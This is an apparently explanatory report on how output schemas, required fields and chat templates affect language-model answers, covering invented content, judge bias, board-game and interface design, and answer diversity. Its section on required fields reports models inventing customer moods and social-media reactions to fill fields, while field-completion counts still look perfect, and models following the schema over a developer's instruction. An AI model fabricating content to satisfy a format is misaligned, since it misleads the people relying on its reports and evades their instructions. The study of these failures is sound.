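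People or language models can also rate the output. Model judges are cheaper, but formatting affects their ratings. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the models preferred Markdown in 73% to 97% of the pairs, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it in 53%. When one answer was just a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter.

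### Required fields and invented content

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked models for information that the input didn't contain. One test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The model had to report the customer's mood, main complaints and a representative quote, either in prose, in JSON that let it mark information as missing, or in JSON that required an answer in every field.

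GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it wrote prose or when the format let it mark information as missing. With required fields, it invented a mood for all 20 customers and complaints for three, yet a count of completed fields would have given this format a perfect score. It never invented a quote. The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available", but the mood field accepted only values from a closed list.

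The format matters less for models that invent content anyway. In another test, Usman asked 13 models how people had reacted to social-media posts whose replies weren't shown. Eight of the nine open models invented reactions at least 82% of the time even when answering in prose. Letting them mark information as missing helped little. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 usually refused to fill in the required fields and explained why in prose, which is honest but can't be parsed as the requested format.

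Required fields can also weaken a developer's control over content. Usman added a system instruction not to infer people's reactions. This instruction had worked well in an earlier test with prose, but it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, when the output had required fields. Each model had only ten trials, but the result fits Lin's finding that some models follow the schema over the prompt.

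### Game designs with and without a schema

In *Generative Ontology*, Cheung (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write 120 board-game designs, 30 in each of four set-ups. An ontology is a structured account of a field's concepts and how they relate. The one used here included rules, such as that a deck-building game must have cards. A consistency error is a contradiction or a missing part, and completeness measures whether the required fields are present.

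| Set-up | Consistency errors per design | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.03 | 100% |
| Schema | 0.10 | 100% |
| Schema and ontology rules, one agent | 0.00 | 83% |
| Full pipeline with several agents | 0.00 | 100% |

The schema removed nearly all the errors. With the ontology rules added, the single agent left out some details. The full pipeline restored them by assigning the mechanics, theme and components to separate agents.

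The schema and ontology rules didn't raise the creative ratings, but the full pipeline did. Cheung reports gains over the single agent of 1.59 on strategic depth, 1.14 on elegance, 1.12 on fun and 0.79 on tension, measured in Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Replayability and social interaction didn't reliably change.

These are the pipeline's average scores out of 10, with those of 20 published games for comparison:

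| Quality | Full pipeline | Published games |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | 8.07 | 8.90 |
| Strategic depth | 8.13 | 8.85 |
| Tension | 8.20 | 8.50 |
| Player agency | 8.23 | 9.00 |
| Replayability | 7.63 | 9.05 |
| Social interaction | 6.93 | 7.20 |
| Elegance | 7.97 | 9.25 |

The pipeline's advantage over the plain prompt may be small. Cheung reports that the plain prompt used about 3,100 tokens per design, or 398 per point of fun, which implies a fun score of about 7.8, compared with 8.07 for the pipeline. The pipeline used more than eight times as many tokens. It also retrieved existing games as examples and revised designs after criticism, so the gains may not come from the separate agents.

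The ratings are weak evidence of quality, because Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the designs and nobody played the games. In the comparison with published games, the published ones averaged 2.80 errors and the generated ones 1.27, partly because the checker didn't recognize some of the published games' specialized components. The generated games' lower error count may also partly reflect simpler designs, since they averaged 7.8 kinds of component and the published games 11.6. Cheung doesn't explain why the pipeline's designs had no errors in the first test but averaged 1.27 in this one.

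### Interface designs without a schema

A schema that lists what to include can also lead a model to add content. In *GameUIAgent* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V3 designed character cards for games. The model wrote each design as JSON, software rendered it as an image, and GPT-4o rated the image out of 10.

| Prompt | Valid JSON | Average tokens | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 98% | 4,534 | 8.0 |
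| Without the worked example | 96% | 3,557 | 7.9 |
| Without the schema | 100% | 728 | 4.8 |

Without the schema, every reply was still valid JSON, but the designs were much poorer. The software may have lowered the ratings by ignoring content stored under unexpected field names. But the model also wrote only about a fifth as much as it did without the worked example, so the software can't account for all the missing content.

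The version without the schema also lacked the rules for game cards and the color system, so some of the content may have come from those rules rather than from the schema.

Removing only the worked example cut the number of design elements by 38% and the variety of colors by 42%, but the judge's rating fell by 0.1 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the rating did not reflect the loss of richness. However, they drew the two sets of designs with different software, which they estimate can change a rating by up to 1.6 points. Three model judges from different companies also showed almost no agreement on a sample of 20 designs, with a score of 0.02 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

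### A fixed structure for short game texts

In *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models* (2026), Munk, Valdivia and Burelli trained a one-billion-parameter model to write propaganda posters for a medieval game. Early posters had a looser structure and ran to more than 300 words. The final structure, in which each poster attacks the target, appeals to the audience and then praises the sender, cut the length to between 100 and 200 words.

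Munk and colleagues say the shorter posters maintained quality, but they publish no ratings of the longer ones. The prompt for the training examples also set a 500-character limit, which may have contributed to the shorter length. The game lost little if the longer posters were mostly padding.

Munk and colleagues also worry that a fixed structure could make the posters repetitive, but they didn't measure this. They suggest varying the structure in the training examples. Ratings of single posters wouldn't show repetition, since each poster could be good even if players soon tired of the pattern.

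The ratings also depended on the judge. GPT-4o, which had written the training examples, passed 94% of the posters from one version of the model. One of the researchers passed 80% by a moderate standard and 45% by a strict one.

### Whether JSON makes answers more alike

The best evidence on current models comes from *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh gave the models 31 short prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times each. The models answered with a single word, either in plain text or in a JSON object.

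For "Pick a word", the most common answer was "serendipity". Its share rose from 41% in ordinary text to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the prompts, Parikh measured how unusual each answer was in bits, based on the other models' answers. An answer with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth scores 3. The average fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary text to 1.58 in JSON.

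The loss varied by model, from 1.31 bits for DeepSeek V3.2 (2.63 to 1.32) to 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5. Only six models changed by a statistically significant amount, and all six became more conventional.

These scores mostly show that different models became more like each other. Within a single model, the ratio of distinct answers to samples fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. A company that uses one model may therefore find that JSON changes the most common answer but barely reduces variety. Claude Fable 5, for example, never named cerulean as a color in ordinary text but always did in JSON.

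Enforcing the schema lowered the score by only another 0.03 bits, so most of the effect came from asking for JSON. XML had a similar effect, YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and square brackets around the answer slightly increased variety. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools, which often involves JSON and XML, is largely responsible. But he tested only one wording for each format, and results for one-word answers may not hold for longer text.

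Luan and colleagues used constrained decoding to have a model with 1.5 billion parameters write 1,000 email addresses under a grammar that allowed every valid form. The addresses reached only 19% of the states in the automaton that tracked the format, so a permissive grammar doesn't produce varied output by itself. They didn't test the model without the grammar, so the study doesn't show whether enforcement reduced variety.

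They then changed the decoding software to favor paths that earlier samples had rarely taken. Coverage rose to 95%, and generation was only slightly slower. The new addresses also tested 59% of the branches in an email-checking program, up from 46%. This variety helps find software bugs, but a company that needs realistic addresses may not want so many rare forms.

### The effect of chat templates

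Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found a much larger loss of variety, but they studied chat templates, not JSON. They gave five small open models the same instructions with and without the usual control tokens and role markers. On one set of story prompts, Llama 3 8B's embedding-based variety score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

Plain-text role labels also reduced variety. In a test of a smaller Llama model on the same story prompts, asking for creativity raised the score only from 0.20 to 0.23, while the bare instruction scored 0.38. Higher temperatures helped less with the template than without it.

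Removing the chat template also reduced control. Yun and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model with chat templates, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow checkable instructions, fell from 31% to 16% when they tested it without one.

Another copy of the model, trained and tested on plain instructions without any template, scored 31% on IFEval and gave more varied output than the templated model on most tasks. The loss of control seems to come from using a format the model wasn't trained on, so control and variety don't always conflict. A company that rents a hosted model can't retrain it this way.

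### Which parts of a schema restrict content

Suppose the help-desk company adds these fields to its ticket:

```
"summary": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 60},
"mood": {"enum": ["calm", "annoyed", "angry"]}
```

The 12-word summary of Dana's email has 64 characters, so it would fail. The mood field has no value for an email that doesn't show the sender's mood, so the model would have to guess. The schema also has no separate field for the deadline, which the model might leave out to keep the summary short.

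The company could use these fields instead:

```
"problem": {"type": "string",
  "description": "What fails, since when, and any error message"},
"deadline": {"type": ["string", "null"],
  "description": "Any deadline, and what the sender must do by then"},
"mood": {"enum": ["calm", "annoyed", "angry", "not stated"]}
```

A parser can check this version just as strictly, but the schema now includes fields for the useful details, and the model can mark two of them as missing. The company would still have to test whether its model uses those options.

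Field descriptions can elicit content from a model, as they did in Mao and colleagues' tests. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that changing only the name of the reasoning field can alter accuracy. But adding many fields may backfire, the way long lists of rules did in Eliav's experiment.

No study seems to have varied length limits, closed lists and field descriptions one at a time and measured the effect on richness. The evidence so far suggests that fixing the names and types of fields needn't reduce content much, while tight length limits and incomplete lists can. Some restrictions are still worth having. The company needs a closed list of categories to route tickets, and its technicians may want a short summary.

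For longer text, such as the drafted answer to Dana, the company could write the text in one call and add the format in a second. In the LaTeX writing test by Lee and colleagues, this cut the loss in quality from 6.8 points to 0.5 for Qwen3 32B and from 13.7 to 6.1 for Qwen3 8B.
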